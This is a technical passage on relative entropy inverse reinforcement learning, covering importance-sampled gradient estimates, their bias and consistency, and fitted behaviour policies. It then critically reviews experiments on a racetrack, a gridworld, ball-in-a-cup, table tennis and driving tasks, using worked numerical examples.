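Levine reaches the same equations by fixing the transition probabilities at their true values before minimising. With a uniform baseline and a fixed horizon, the causal method is therefore the relative entropy problem restricted to distributions that a policy can produce. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) points out that, without this restriction, the best distribution over paths may not factor into a policy and the true dynamics.

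Gleave and Toyer give a second reason for using causal entropy. The ordinary entropy of a trajectory distribution includes the unpredictability of the transitions, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain results. Osa and colleagues call this extra term "bonus entropy". The relative entropy method avoids this bias because its reference distribution contains the dynamics, so P does not favour an action whose results are unpredictable but equally rewarding. P is still biased towards actions whose results differ in reward.

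### Why reweighting trajectories cannot supply the correction

The relative entropy method weights a recorded trajectory by its actions and feature counts. Without discounting, the causal model gives a trajectory τ the probability

D(τ) exp(θ·f(τ) − V(s₁) − luck(τ)),

where D(τ) is the probability of the starting state and the transitions, and s₁ is the starting state. The term luck(τ) adds up, over the steps, how much the value of the state that actually followed exceeded the average value of the states that could have followed.

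A winning gamble in the example has a reward of 4 and luck of 4 − 0.4 = 3.6. A losing one has a reward of 0 and luck of −0.4. Subtracting luck leaves 0.4 in both cases, so the causal model gives them the same weight. Without this subtraction, the factor exp(θ·f) makes the winning gamble's weight 55 times the losing one's.

The learner can't compute a trajectory's luck from that trajectory alone, because it records only one of the states that could have followed each action. If the learner used that one state in place of the average, the computed luck would always be zero and the correction would leave the weights unchanged. In a small problem, the learner could average over many recordings of the same action in the same state, but that amounts to estimating the dynamics. With continuous states, the same state may never appear twice. The correction therefore needs a model of the dynamics or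 some other estimate of expected future value, and the relative entropy method was designed to work without either.

### The objection from Herman and colleagues

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) object in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* that the relative entropy method is based on the 2008 model, so it lacks the advantages of causal entropy and can be unsuitable for random environments. They tested the method on a navigation task built from a satellite image. A move succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in forest, so the expert had to weigh shortcuts through the forest against longer but more reliable routes.

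The relative entropy method predicted new demonstrations less well than a causal entropy method did. Herman and colleagues say this is "probably" because the 2008 model doesn't fully account for random transitions. The mathematics makes this plausible, but the test also favoured the causal method because the simulated expert followed a causal entropy policy, the form of behaviour that method assumes. The lack of real non-expert trajectories further complicated the comparison. The researchers estimated the dynamics and the expert's policy from the demonstrations, then simulated trajectories from those estimates. Both methods used the same estimated dynamics, but only the relative entropy method also depended on a finite set of simulated samples. Repeating the test with moves that always succeed would help show how much of the gap came from randomness.

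### When the distortion is absent or small

If every action has only one possible outcome, there is no luck to subtract. Gleave and Toyer prove that the causal and ordinary maximum entropy models are then identical if the starting state is also fixed, and *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes the same equivalence for deterministic dynamics. If the starting state varies, P can still give more weight to easy starting states. The learner can prevent this by normalising the model separately for each starting state.

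Deterministic dynamics can still be unknown. The relative entropy method works well for a machine that responds almost identically each time, even if nobody can model its motion accurately. The taxi study also avoided the problem because its road network was deterministic. Boularias and colleagues, however, used a racetrack and a gridworld in 2011, and moves could fail in both.

When outcomes are random but differ little in reward, the relative entropy model values an action at roughly its expected reward plus half the variance of that reward. At θ = 0.1, the risky action's expected reward is 0.04 and half its variance is about 0.007, so the two models make almost the same choices. If the coin in the earlier example added or subtracted only 0.1, the learned weight for B would be about 0.95. For the models to agree this closely, the variance must be small after multiplying by the reward weights,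 and small random effects can add up over a long episode.

Planning with the learned reward in the true dynamics is safer than copying P's action probabilities. In the gamble, an ordinary planner would take the safe action even with the weight of 0.27. But planning this way doesn't correct the learned trade-offs between features, as the example with A and B shows. The weights are least reliable when some actions carry a small chance of a very large reward or penalty, or when chance affects some features much more than others.

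## Estimating the gradient from stored trajectories

To find θ, the learner needs the average feature counts under the model distribution P, but it can't list or simulate the trajectories. Boularias and colleagues estimate the averages by importance sampling from N non-expert trajectories recorded in the real environment. They don't need a model of the environment because the dynamics cancel in the importance weights.

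### How the dynamics cancel

The calculation involves three distributions over trajectories:

| Distribution | Probability of τ | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Q | D(τ) U(τ) | the designer's choice of reference behaviour |
| Sampling | D(τ) π(τ) | the policy that made the recordings |
| Model P | D(τ) U(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ) | the baseline and the current reward weights |

As before, D(τ) is the factor of the trajectory's probability that comes from the starting state and the transitions, and U(τ) is the factor that comes from the baseline policy's actions. The term π(τ) is the product of the probabilities that the sampling policy gives to the recorded action at each step.

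The importance weight of a recorded trajectory is its probability under P divided by its probability under the sampling distribution:

D(τ) U(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / [Z(θ) D(τ) π(τ)] = U(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / [Z(θ) π(τ)].

D(τ) appears above and below the line, so it cancels. It is still inside Z(θ), which sums over all trajectories. But Z(θ) is also the average of (U(τ)/π(τ)) exp(θ·f(τ)) over trajectories drawn from the sampling distribution, so the same recordings can estimate it. Write the weight without Z(θ) as

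w_j = (U(τ_j) / π(τ_j)) exp(θ·f(τ_j)).

The estimate of Z(θ) is then the average of the w_j, and the estimated gradient for feature i is

f̂_i − Σ w_j f_i(τ_j) / Σ w_j − α_i ε_i.

The middle term is a self-normalised estimate. Every quantity in it comes from the recorded states and actions or from the two policies.

The dynamics still affect the result. If a manoeuvre usually fails, most recordings of it end in failure, and the weighted average includes those failures in roughly the right proportion. In Osa and colleagues' terms, the estimated feature counts implicitly encode the system dynamics.

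The cancellation requires the recordings to come from the environment that P describes, with the same distribution of starting states. This is easy to arrange for one robot in one laboratory, but harder with people. In table tennis, for example, the opponent is part of the environment. Muelling and colleagues included non-expert games in which they told the opponent to return the ball "nicely", alongside games where the opponent played to win. The same stroke leads to different returns in the two kinds of game, so the dynamics cancel only approximately.

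### The two parts of the weight

The first factor, U(τ)/π(τ), corrects for the difference between the sampling policy and the baseline policy. If the sampling policy produces a sequence of actions twice as often as the baseline policy would, each recording of that sequence counts half as much. This factor doesn't involve θ, so it stays fixed throughout learning. The factor equals 1 for every trajectory if the sampling policy is the baseline policy.

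The second factor, exp(θ·f(τ)), gives high-reward trajectories more weight in the corrected sample. It equals 1 for every trajectory when θ is zero, and it changes at each update. Owen (2018) calls this kind of reweighting exponential tilting in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*. It is usually used to choose a convenient sampling distribution, but here the sampling distribution is already fixed, and the tilt defines the target distribution.

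A constant shared by all the weights cancels, so with a uniform baseline and trajectories of equal length, the learner can replace U(τ) with 1. Snoswell and colleagues propose this replacement for fitting the maximum entropy model from samples. They warn that shorter trajectories will have larger weights when lengths differ. But for samples from a random policy, the formula appears to give longer trajectories the larger weights. With two equally likely actions, 1/π(τ) is 32 for a trajectory of five steps and 1,024 for one of ten.

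### The algorithm

The inputs are the demonstrations, the N non-expert trajectories, the probabilities that U and π give to each recorded action, the slacks ε_i, a step size and a tolerance.

1. Average the feature counts of the demonstrations to get f̂.
2. For each non-expert trajectory, add up its feature counts f(τ_j) and compute its log-correction c_j = ln U(τ_j) − ln π(τ_j).
3. Set every reward weight to zero.
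4. Give each trajectory the score c_j + θ·f(τ_j). Subtract the largest score from all of them, exponentiate, and divide by the sum.
5. Use the results as weights to average the stored feature counts.
6. For each feature, subtract this average and α_i ε_i from f̂_i, and move θ_i by the step size times the result.
7. If θ has changed by less than the tolerance, stop and return it. Otherwise go back to step 4.

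Subtracting the largest score in step 4 keeps the exponentials within the range a computer can store, and it cancels in the division.

Muelling and colleagues' published version of this procedure uses a step size of 1, which works only if the feature counts vary little. Suppose the two-action example from earlier runs for 40 steps and the expert averages 30 A's. At θ = 0 the model averages 20, so the first step takes θ to 10. The model then averages almost 40, and the next step takes θ back almost to zero. θ keeps alternating between these values and never settles at the correct value of 1.10. A shrinking step size prevents this, and it also reduces how much weights hover around zero when zero is their best value. However, θ may then change slowly even far from the maximum, so it is safer to also check that the weighted averages are within their slacks of f̂.

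Each pass through steps 4 to 6 takes about 2Nd multiplications and N exponentials for N trajectories and d features. The horizon and the number of states affect only the computation in step 2, which is done once. In the ball-in-a-cup task, with 290 features and 1,000 sampled trajectories, a pass takes about 580,000 multiplications, well under a second on an ordinary computer. In the racetrack task, with 5,100 states, five actions and 40-step trajectories, a backward pass through a model of the track would cover about a million combinations of state, action and step for each update of θ. The sampled gradient takes about 6,000 multiplications with 1,000 stored trajectories and the track's three features.

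### Reusing the same trajectories

The learner collects no new trajectories between updates. When θ changes, the stored trajectories keep their feature counts and corrections, and only the tilt changes. Owen calls this kind of reuse "what-if" simulation, which uses a sample from one distribution to estimate averages under many others.

The relative entropy method also needs no planning or reinforcement learning between updates, only at the end if someone wants a policy for the learned reward. In the model-free version of maximum margin planning that Boularias and colleagues used for comparison, a reinforcement learning algorithm had to find a near-optimal policy from fresh trials at every step. Kurzer, Bitzer and Zöllner (2022), in *Learning Reward Models for Cooperative Trajectory Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also generate new trajectories after each update, with a planner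 that searches for good driving manoeuvres under the current reward. This keeps the samples close to the behaviour the current reward favours, but it requires a simulator and a planner fast enough to run at every update.

The drawback is that the same sampling error enters every gradient, because the set of trajectories is fixed. A method that draws new samples at each update can average out some of its errors over time. With a fixed set, the only way to reduce the error is to add trajectories, since running more iterations reuses the same data.

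### Eight trajectories by hand

The correct weight is again θ = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 in the two-action example with a horizon of 4, no slack, a baseline that picks A half the time, and an expert who averages 3 A's per trajectory.

Suppose the baseline policy also produced eight non-expert trajectories, containing 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 A's. The correction is 1 for all of them, and at θ = ln 3 the tilt is 3 to the power of the number of A's. The weights are therefore 3, 3, 9, 9, 9, 27, 27 and 81, which add up to 168. Multiplying each count by its weight and adding gives 546, so the estimated average is

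546 / 168 = 3.25.

The estimate is too high because one trajectory of four A's makes up an eighth of the recordings, while the baseline produces four A's only a sixteenth of the time. That trajectory has 48% of the total weight. The estimated gradient is 3 − 3.25 = −0.25, but the true gradient is zero, so the learner would move θ away from its correct value and stop at θ ≈ 0.79, where the weighted average is 3.

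The effective sample size measures how much the uneven weights cost. Owen derives it from the variance of a weighted average. If independent values have variance σ² and the weights are fixed, the variance is σ² Σ w_j² / (Σ w_j)². An unweighted average of n values has variance σ²/n, so the weighted one is as precise as

(Σ w_j)² / Σ w_j² = 168² / 8,280 ≈ 3.4

equally weighted samples. As Owen points out, the weights in importance sampling are not fixed but depend on the same samples as the values. The large-sample variance formula for self-normalised estimates allows for this dependence. In this example it gives almost the same answer, with eight recordings worth about 3.4 draws from P itself.

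Now suppose a different sampling policy, which picks A with probability 0.6, had produced the same eight trajectories. The baseline, and so the exact answer of 3, are unchanged. A trajectory with m A's now has the correction (0.5/0.6)^m (0.5/0.4)^(4−m):

| A's | Trajectories | Correction | Tilt | Weight of each | Share of total, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.63 | 3 | 4.9 | 4.2% |
| 2 | 3 | 1.09 | 9 | 9.8 | 8.3% |
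| 3 | 2 | 0.72 | 27 | 19.5 | 16.7% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.48 | 81 | 39.1 | 33.3% |

Each extra A now doubles the weight instead of tripling it, because this sampling policy is closer to the expert. The weights are therefore more even, and the effective sample size is 5.2. The estimated average is about 2.92, which is now slightly too low because these trajectories average 2.25 A's, while a policy that picks A 60% of the time would average 2.4.

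### Biased, but consistent

The self-normalised estimate is a ratio of two averages. Each average is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average if the recording were repeated many times. But the expected value of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the expected values, so the estimate is biased.

The bias is easiest to see with one trajectory. Its weight divided by the sum of the weights is 1, so the estimate is simply that trajectory's feature count, whatever θ is. In the example where the baseline supplies the samples, the expected estimate is 2 A's instead of 3. With two trajectories it rises to about 2.39. For large N the bias is approximately

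−(1/N) E[ω² (f − μ)],

where ω is the importance weight including Z(θ), μ is the true average under P, and the expectation is over the sampling distribution. In the example this is −1.46/N. With 100 trajectories the bias is about −0.015 and the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.13, so random error matters far more.

Estimates from small samples are therefore biased towards the average of the raw recordings. When the expert has more of a feature than the recordings do, the estimate of the model's average tends to be too low, which pushes the reward weight too high. In any one set of recordings, chance can easily outweigh this bias, as it did with the eight trajectories above.

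The estimate is also consistent, meaning it converges to the true value as N grows. Both averages converge by the law of large numbers, and so does their ratio. Deligiannidis, Jacob and colleagues (2024) state in *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis–Hastings with an unbounded weight function* that the main condition is that the sampling distribution gives positive probability to everything the target distribution does. Here, the sampling policy must have some chance of taking every action that the baseline policy could take.

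Deligiannidis and colleagues also review research on optimisation with biased gradients. Depending on its size, the bias can leave a permanent error, change the speed of convergence or have no significant effect. Most methods in that literature draw new samples as they run, so random errors average out and the bias can become the larger problem. Random errors don't average out when a method reuses stored trajectories.

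Dividing by the sum of the weights is worthwhile even when Z(θ) is known. In the example Z is 16, and using that value in the first calculation gives 546 / (8 × 16) ≈ 4.27 A's in four steps, which is impossible. The self-normalised estimate is a weighted average of the recorded counts, so it always lies between the smallest and the largest of them. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) uses this property to show that the bias can't exceed twice the largest absolute value of the quantity being averaged, and derives a second bound that shrinks to zero as N grows.

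### Why the sampled problem is still concave

Replacing Z(θ) with its estimate gives a sampled version of the dual function:

ĝ(θ) = θ·f̂ − ln [(1/N) Σ w_j] − Σ ε_i |θ_i|.

Differentiating it gives exactly the estimated gradient above, so the algorithm climbs the same function of θ at every iteration. Boularias and colleagues call their procedure stochastic gradient descent, but the gradient is not random once the recordings are fixed.

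The function ĝ is concave for the same reason as g, except that the variances and covariances are now those of the stored feature counts under the current weights. This holds for any set of recordings, however small or unrepresentative, as long as the reward is linear in θ. Kurzer and colleagues also tried a neural network as the reward, in which case concavity is not guaranteed.

ĝ is the exact dual of a smaller problem, in which the N recordings are the only possible trajectories and the baseline gives each one a probability proportional to U(τ_j)/π(τ_j). If no weighted average of the recordings matches the expert's averages to within the slack, this smaller problem has no solution and ĝ has no maximum.

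The value of ĝ is less reliable than its shape. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the sampled estimate of Z is unbiased as long as the sampling distribution is positive for every trajectory. But the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is too low on average, because the logarithm curves downwards. Since ĝ subtracts this logarithm, it is too high on average, and a small set of stored trajectories tends to make the learned reward seem to explain the expert better than it does.

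### Fitting the missing action probabilities

A robot that acts at random can log the probability of each action it takes, but people can't, and old robot data often lacks these probabilities. Without them, the learner has to estimate π if the designer wants a particular baseline, such as a uniform one.

Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, fit the sampling policy by maximum likelihood and use the fitted probabilities in the weights. They do this for policy evaluation, which uses recordings of one policy to predict how much reward another would earn. With few states and actions, the fitted probability of an action in a state is the number of times the action was taken there divided by the number of visits to that state. For continuous actions, they fit a Gaussian distribution whose mean is predicted by a neural network.

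One might expect this to be worse than using the true probabilities. Hanna and colleagues found that it often gives a smaller mean squared error, provided the fit uses the same recordings as the estimate. The eight trajectories show how this can happen. They contain 18 A's in 32 actions, so the fitted probability of A is 0.5625. Keeping the uniform baseline and using this value in place of the true one changes the results as follows:

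| Probability of A in the weights | Estimated average at θ = ln 3 | Effective sample size | Learned θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, if that is the true value | 3.25 | 3.4 | 0.79 |
| 0.6, if that is the true value | 2.92 | 5.2 | 1.19 |
| 0.5625, fitted | 3.05 | 4.4 | 1.04 |
| Exact answer | 3 | | 1.10 |

The fitted probability gives a better estimate than the true one in both cases. If the true probability is 0.5, the recordings contain more A's than expected. The fitted probability includes this excess, so using it in the importance weights corrects for it. The same method can't correct for chance variation in the transitions, because the true transition probabilities are unknown.

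*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) explains the effect mathematically. In a one-step problem, fitting the policy is equivalent to predicting each action's average reward from the data and using the importance weights only to correct the prediction's errors. This lowers the variance in large samples but adds bias in small ones. Even if the real policy ignores earlier states and actions, letting the fitted policy depend on them lowers the large-sample variance further and again raises the small-sample bias.

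These results assume that the fitted policy family contains the true policy. Hanna and colleagues prove that the estimate is then consistent, and that its large-sample variance is no higher than with the true probabilities. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the fitted probabilities stay above a positive minimum. Both groups studied policy evaluation, so a benefit for learning rewards is plausible but doesn't follow directly from their experiments.

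The assumption about the family can easily fail when the recordings come from several people. Suppose one player always chooses A and another always chooses B, with equally many recordings of each. A single policy fitted to the pooled data picks A half the time and gives four A's in a row a probability of 1/16, although half the recordings are four A's in a row. A fit that uses earlier actions would avoid this mistake, because the first action reveals who is playing. Fitting each player separately would also work.

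Small errors in the fitted probabilities can build up, because π(τ) multiplies them together. If the fit is 5% too low at every step of one kind of trajectory, the weight is 23% too high after four steps and nearly eight times its correct value after forty. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes the error only if all trajectories share it. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) derives a bound on the resulting bias for the ordinary estimate, which does not divide by the sum of the weights. The bound grows exponentially with the horizon, and the paper gives an example in which the bias grows that fast.

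A policy that is too flexible causes a different problem. In a continuous environment, the recordings may never contain the same state twice. A model that memorises them would give every recorded action a probability of 1, so π(τ) would be 1 for every trajectory. With a uniform baseline, the correction would then be the same for every trajectory and would cancel, leaving the estimate uncorrected. Hanna and colleagues suggest using separate validation data to choose how flexible the fitted policy should be.

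### Taking the recordings as the baseline

The learner can avoid using action probabilities by making the recorded behaviour the baseline. Then U = π by definition, the correction is 1, and the weight is exp(θ·f(τ)). This requires no assumption about how the people in the recordings chose their actions, but it does assume that they are a sensible reference, because the reward now measures how the expert differs from them.

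If the sampling policy picks A with probability 0.6, the learned θ converges to ln 2 ≈ 0.69 as the number of recordings grows, compared with 1.10 for a uniform baseline. Both values are correct for their own baselines. If one novice supplies half the trajectories, that novice's habits make up half the baseline, and adding more of their games would also change the learned reward.

Muelling and colleagues used weights of this form for their table tennis data. They describe the reference distribution as uniform, and explain that they wanted the most informative reward and did not intend to transfer the expert's policy to a robot. But giving every recording the same prior probability makes the reference uniform only over the recorded rallies, and players do not choose their strokes uniformly. As the number of rallies grows, the reference approaches the play of the people in the non-expert set.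 The learned reward is therefore best interpreted as describing what the expert did differently from those players.

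## Experiments with random samples and with recorded novices

In 2011, Boularias and colleagues tested the relative entropy method on three tasks: a simulated racetrack, a gridworld and the ball-in-a-cup game. In the first two, the non-expert trajectories came from an agent acting at random. In 2014, Muelling and colleagues applied the method to table tennis, using non-expert trajectories from people. The method did well in all four tasks, but some were much easier tests than others.

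### A racetrack and a gridworld

To judge a learned reward in the two navigation tasks, Boularias and colleagues computed the best policy for it using the true transition probabilities, then measured how much true reward that policy earned. This keeps the weaknesses of any particular reinforcement learning algorithm out of the comparison. But a learner without a model couldn't plan this way, so the results describe only the learned reward.

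The racetrack had 5,100 states, one for each pairing of 204 positions with 25 combinations of horizontal and vertical speed. The controller had five actions at each step: accelerate or brake along either axis, or do nothing. Acceleration and braking worked 90% of the time at low speed but only 20% at high speed. A car that would have left the track stayed where it was and lost all its speed. The true reward was 5 for reaching the finish line, −1 for a move off the track and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.99.

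The learner had ten demonstrations of 40 steps each and a varying number of trajectories from a uniform sampling policy. Its three features marked the finish line, driving off the track, and every step. Boularias and colleagues compared it with three alternatives:

- The maximum entropy method, with a model of the dynamics estimated from random trajectories.
- The model-free version of maximum margin planning.
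- A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copied the expert's most common action in the closest states that the expert had visited.

The relative entropy and maximum entropy methods learned rewards close to the true one, and the resulting policies were nearly optimal. Maximum margin planning did worse despite using more data than the plots show, since they count only the trials within one update and the method needed new trials at every update. The classifier also reached optimal driving, but it needed about 100 demonstrations.

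Two features of the setup made this task considerably easier for the maximum entropy method. Boularias and colleagues gave it the list of possible next states for every state and action, so it had to estimate only the success probabilities. Every race also began on the same line, so a few random trajectories covered the relevant part of the track.

The task was also easy for the relative entropy method. When trajectories have equal length, the feature that marks every step has no influence, so the method has only two weights to find. Many combinations of a positive weight on finishing and a negative weight on leaving the track produce almost the same driving. Near-optimal laps are therefore weak evidence that the learner found the right ratio between the two weights.

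Boularias and colleagues don't report the slack they used, but it must have been small. If a car crosses the finish line once in 40 steps, its feature count for finishing is at most 1. Their printed formula with δ = 0.05 gives a slack of about 1.7, which would leave the weight on finishing at zero. The standard form, R_i √(ln(2d/δ) / (2n)), gives a slack of about 16 for the three features and ten demonstrations here.

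The gridworld had 50 by 50 cells and four possible moves. A move succeeded with probability 0.7 and otherwise took the agent to a random neighbouring cell. The goal in the upper-right corner was worth 1, and every other cell was worth −1 with probability one in three and 0 otherwise. Each trajectory lasted 100 steps and could start anywhere. The learner again had ten demonstrations.

Here the relative entropy method learned a reward similar to the expert's from only ten random trajectories. The maximum entropy method failed to learn the high reward at the goal, and its policy earned an average reward of zero. Boularias and colleagues attribute this to an inaccurate model, because the random starting points spread the data thinly over the grid. Ten trajectories contain 1,000 steps, while the grid has 10,000 combinations of state and action. A model that assumed moves work the same way in every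 cell would have needed far less data, so the result is evidence that trajectory weighting does better than a poorly estimated model, but not that it does better than models in general.

It is surprising that ten random trajectories were enough, because a random walk rarely finds the goal. If its steps spread evenly over the 2,500 cells, ten trajectories contain an average of 0.4 visits to the goal, so at least 60% of such sets would contain none. In those sets, the weighted average of a feature marking the goal is zero for any reward weights, while its average in the demonstrations is positive. With a small enough slack, the gradient stays positive and the weight on the goal grows until the learner stops.

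This would give the goal a large reward, which happens to be correct, but the size of the reward would depend on the stopping rule. Boularias and colleagues don't list the gridworld's features, so this explanation is plausible but not certain. If it is right, the method succeeded because the task needed only a large positive reward at the goal.

### Catching a ball in a cup

In the third task, ball-in-a-cup, the state consists of the positions and velocities of the ball and cup, and the actions are accelerations of the cup. Boularias and colleagues recorded 17 human movements with motion capture and filtered them to fit their simulator. They used 10 successful movements as demonstrations.

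The 29 initial features included the positions and velocities, their squares, the distance and angle between the ball and the cup, and whether the ball was in the cup. Multiplying each feature by ten weighting functions, each centred on a different moment, gave 290 features. The reward could therefore change during the movement, for example by favouring upward speed early on and a short distance between ball and cup near the end.

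Nobody knew the true reward, so the experiment tested whether a policy trained on the learned reward caught the ball. With 1,000 sampled trajectories, the relative entropy method averaged a 100% success rate over three runs. The model-free version of maximum margin planning needed more samples, and the experiment included no model-based method for comparison.

Searching over all possible movements was infeasible, so Boularias and colleagues started the policy search from the seven remaining human movements, altered slightly so that the ball no longer went straight into the cup. The learned reward therefore only had to guide a local search from a near miss to a catch. Whether it could guide a robot from an arbitrary movement remains untested.

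One of the features was also close to being the goal itself. A reward with a positive weight only on having the ball in the cup would have ranked every catch above every miss. It would have given the search no guidance before the first catch, so the other features may have helped a great deal. A comparison with that simple reward would have shown how much, but Boularias and colleagues did not include one.

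### Table tennis against the same opponent

Muelling and colleagues had only their recordings of seven players against the same opponent, and no simulator. Five of the players had never belonged to a club. The other two, like the opponent, had played in one for at least eight years. Each player played a cooperative game, a competitive game against a gentle opponent and a fully competitive game. The rackets allowed no spin because spin was hard to measure.

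The demonstrations came from the only fully competitive game that the opponent lost, in which the expert won 41 of 75 rallies. The non-expert set included the expert's own cooperative game, played to keep the ball going, along with the games of the novices and of the club player who lost.

Each rally was a trajectory, with each stroke as one step. The features described where the ball landed, its speed and angles, its distance from the opponent, and whether the player won or lost the rally. Muelling and colleagues compared the relative entropy method with two methods adapted from Abbeel and Ng. One searched for weights that separated the expert's average feature counts over a whole game from the other players' averages. The other compared the expert's next few strokes with those of other players in similar situations.

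They learned the reward seven times. Each time they left out 20 of the expert's competitive rallies and either one losing player or the expert's cooperative game. They then compared the average reward per stroke in the two sets they had left out. For this comparison they ignored the reward for winning and losing, which had the largest weight under every method and would have made the players easy to tell apart.

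The table shows how far each player's average reward fell below the expert's. The points are from the fully competitive game, in which the opponent scored 33 against each player.

| Rallies left out | Points won | Relative entropy | Margin between games | Margin between situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive 1 | 13 | 0.70 | 1.01 | 1.16 |
| Naive 2 | 17 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Naive 3 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.24 |
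| Naive 4 | 5 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 0.86 |
| Naive 5 | 17 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Skilled 1 | 20 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Expert, cooperative game | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

All the gaps are positive, so each method gave the expert's competitive play the highest average reward. The relative entropy gaps are mostly smaller than the others, but this doesn't mean the method is worse at telling players apart, because each method sets its own scale for the weights, and doubling the weights would double the gaps.

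The order of the players is more informative. The relative entropy method and the margin between games rank the six losing players identically. For both methods, the rank correlation between the gaps and the points lost is about 0.84, compared with 0.72 for the margin between situations. With only six players, even 0.84 is not quite significant at the usual 5% level.

Naive 2 is the main anomaly. This player had never trained in a club and won fewer points than Skilled 1, yet had a much smaller gap under every method. Muelling and colleagues suggest that Naive 2 chose shots similar to the expert's but executed them badly, or that the features missed something important. They favour the first explanation because Naive 2 also scored 12 points in the game against the gentler opponent, the most of any novice. All three methods show the smaller gap, so the cause is probably the play or the features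 rather than how any one method fits the weights.

The cooperative game gives better evidence that the learned reward measures strategy in the choice of shots, and not just how well a player controls the ball. The same expert, with the same physical skill, had a relative entropy gap of 0.55 when playing cooperatively, which is larger than the gap for Naive 5, who was playing to win.

The weights also suggested a strategy in which the expert tended to play diagonally to the opponent's backhand, drawing the opponent to one side, and then sometimes placed the ball far away on the other side. The relative entropy method and the margin between situations agreed on the most important features but disagreed on some weaker ones. For example, they gave opposite signs to the distance between the bounce and the opponent along the length of the table.

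Muelling and colleagues tested ten features or groups of features separately. Under the relative entropy reward, five differed significantly between the expert and the others, with p-values from 0.01 to 0.046. A standard correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005, which none of the five meets. Their paper reports four degrees of freedom for the tests, but the p-values fit five, the right number for six players.

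The study had only one expert and one opponent. Leaving out a novice tests whether the reward generalises to another novice, but the 20 unused expert rallies came from the same player and game as the 55 used for learning. The reward could therefore include that player's personal habits, or tactics that worked only against that opponent. Muelling and colleagues also didn't use the reward to train a player or a robot, so the study doesn't test whether following it would win rallies.

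It is also unclear which trajectories they reweighted. They write that they reused both expert and non-expert rallies to estimate the gradient, but their printed algorithm sums over only the non-expert rallies. The choice affects the result. Suppose each trajectory has a single step, the expert picks action A 75% of the time, and the non-experts pick it 50% of the time. With 100 non-expert trajectories alone, the learned weight on A is 1.10. Adding 50 expert trajectories to the sum raises the proportion that pick A to 58% and lowers the weight to 0.76.

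Including the expert's rallies ensures that some weighted average of the rallies can match the expert's feature counts, because all the weight could fall on the demonstrations. But the reward would then measure how the expert differs from a mixture that already contains the expert, so it would understate the differences.

### Later comparisons on fixed data

In the most direct later comparison, other methods outperformed the relative entropy method. Klein (2013), in *Contributions à l'apprentissage par renforcement inverse*, developed two methods for problems in which data are hard to collect. He compared them with the relative entropy method because it needed the least information of the existing methods.

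Klein's first method, SCIRL, trains a classifier to predict the expert's actions from the feature counts the expert can expect to accumulate after each one, and uses the classifier's weights as the reward weights. The second, CSI, trains an ordinary classifier and fits a reward to its scores. Both can run on demonstrations alone by using rules of thumb about actions the expert didn't take.

One test used mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The expert supplied between 10 and 300 individual steps. The relative entropy method also received 1,000 random trajectories of five steps each. For each learned reward, Klein trained a policy from the same random data and counted the steps the policy needed to reach the goal from random starting points, across 100 repetitions.

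The relative entropy method did only slightly better than a classifier that copied the expert's actions. SCIRL beat both once it had 30 expert steps, and it nearly matched the expert once the data included a complete trajectory. CSI performed about as well as SCIRL, except with ten expert steps, where it was clearly better.

The second test used a highway simulator with 3,645 state-action pairs. The expert's reward favoured speed and penalised collisions and driving off the road. The demonstrations ranged from three trajectories of three steps to 20 trajectories of 20 steps, and the relative entropy method also received 100 random trajectories of ten steps. Klein could plan with the true dynamics here, so the results depended less on policy learning.

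This time the relative entropy method did far better than the copying classifier and came close to the two new methods, SCIRL and CSI. Klein had to zoom in on the range from 6.0 to 7.6 to separate the three on the plot. CSI was significantly better than SCIRL from 49 expert steps on, and the relative entropy method stayed slightly behind SCIRL. Neither new method used the 1,000 random steps.

The comparison was not entirely fair to the relative entropy method, which assumes that all trajectories have the same horizon. In the highway test, each step adds one count to a single feature. With a discount factor of 0.9, the feature counts add up to about 8.8 for a 20-step demonstration and 6.5 for a ten-step random trajectory, so no weighting of the random trajectories can match the demonstration's counts. The horizons matched only when the demonstrations also had ten steps.

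In mountain car, the demonstrations could be much longer than the five-step random trajectories. The demonstrations also started in one part of the valley, while the random trajectories started anywhere, so the probabilities of the starting states did not cancel in the importance weights. These mismatches may have hurt the method, but it is hard to know how much, because some changes to the reward, such as adding the same amount at every step, need not change which policy is best.

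The published papers on the two methods add little to this comparison. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, Klein, Geist and colleagues compared SCIRL with a classifier and with Abbeel and Ng's method on the highway simulator. They noted that the relative entropy method needs non-expert samples, but did not test it. In *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*, Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013) evaluated CSI on the same two problems as the thesis.

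Later benchmarks used similar data but compared different methods. *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (2019) tested a neural network method on fixed sets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 expert episodes, with SCIRL among the baselines. The new method performed almost as well as the expert with about a tenth of the data the baselines needed. SCIRL was less reliable than in Klein's tests, partly because its heuristics were hard to tune.

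*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) comes closer to the setting of the relative entropy method. Its learners had ten expert trajectories and a separate fixed set of recordings from simulated walking and running robots. They used the recordings to train a model of the dynamics instead of weighting the recorded trajectories. On two of the three robots, the paper's new methods and a related model-based method did significantly better than the other baselines. On the third, most methods performed similarly, but two of the model-based ones did worse and varied more on one set of recordings. The relative entropy method was not among the named baselines, so we can't tell from these results how it compares.

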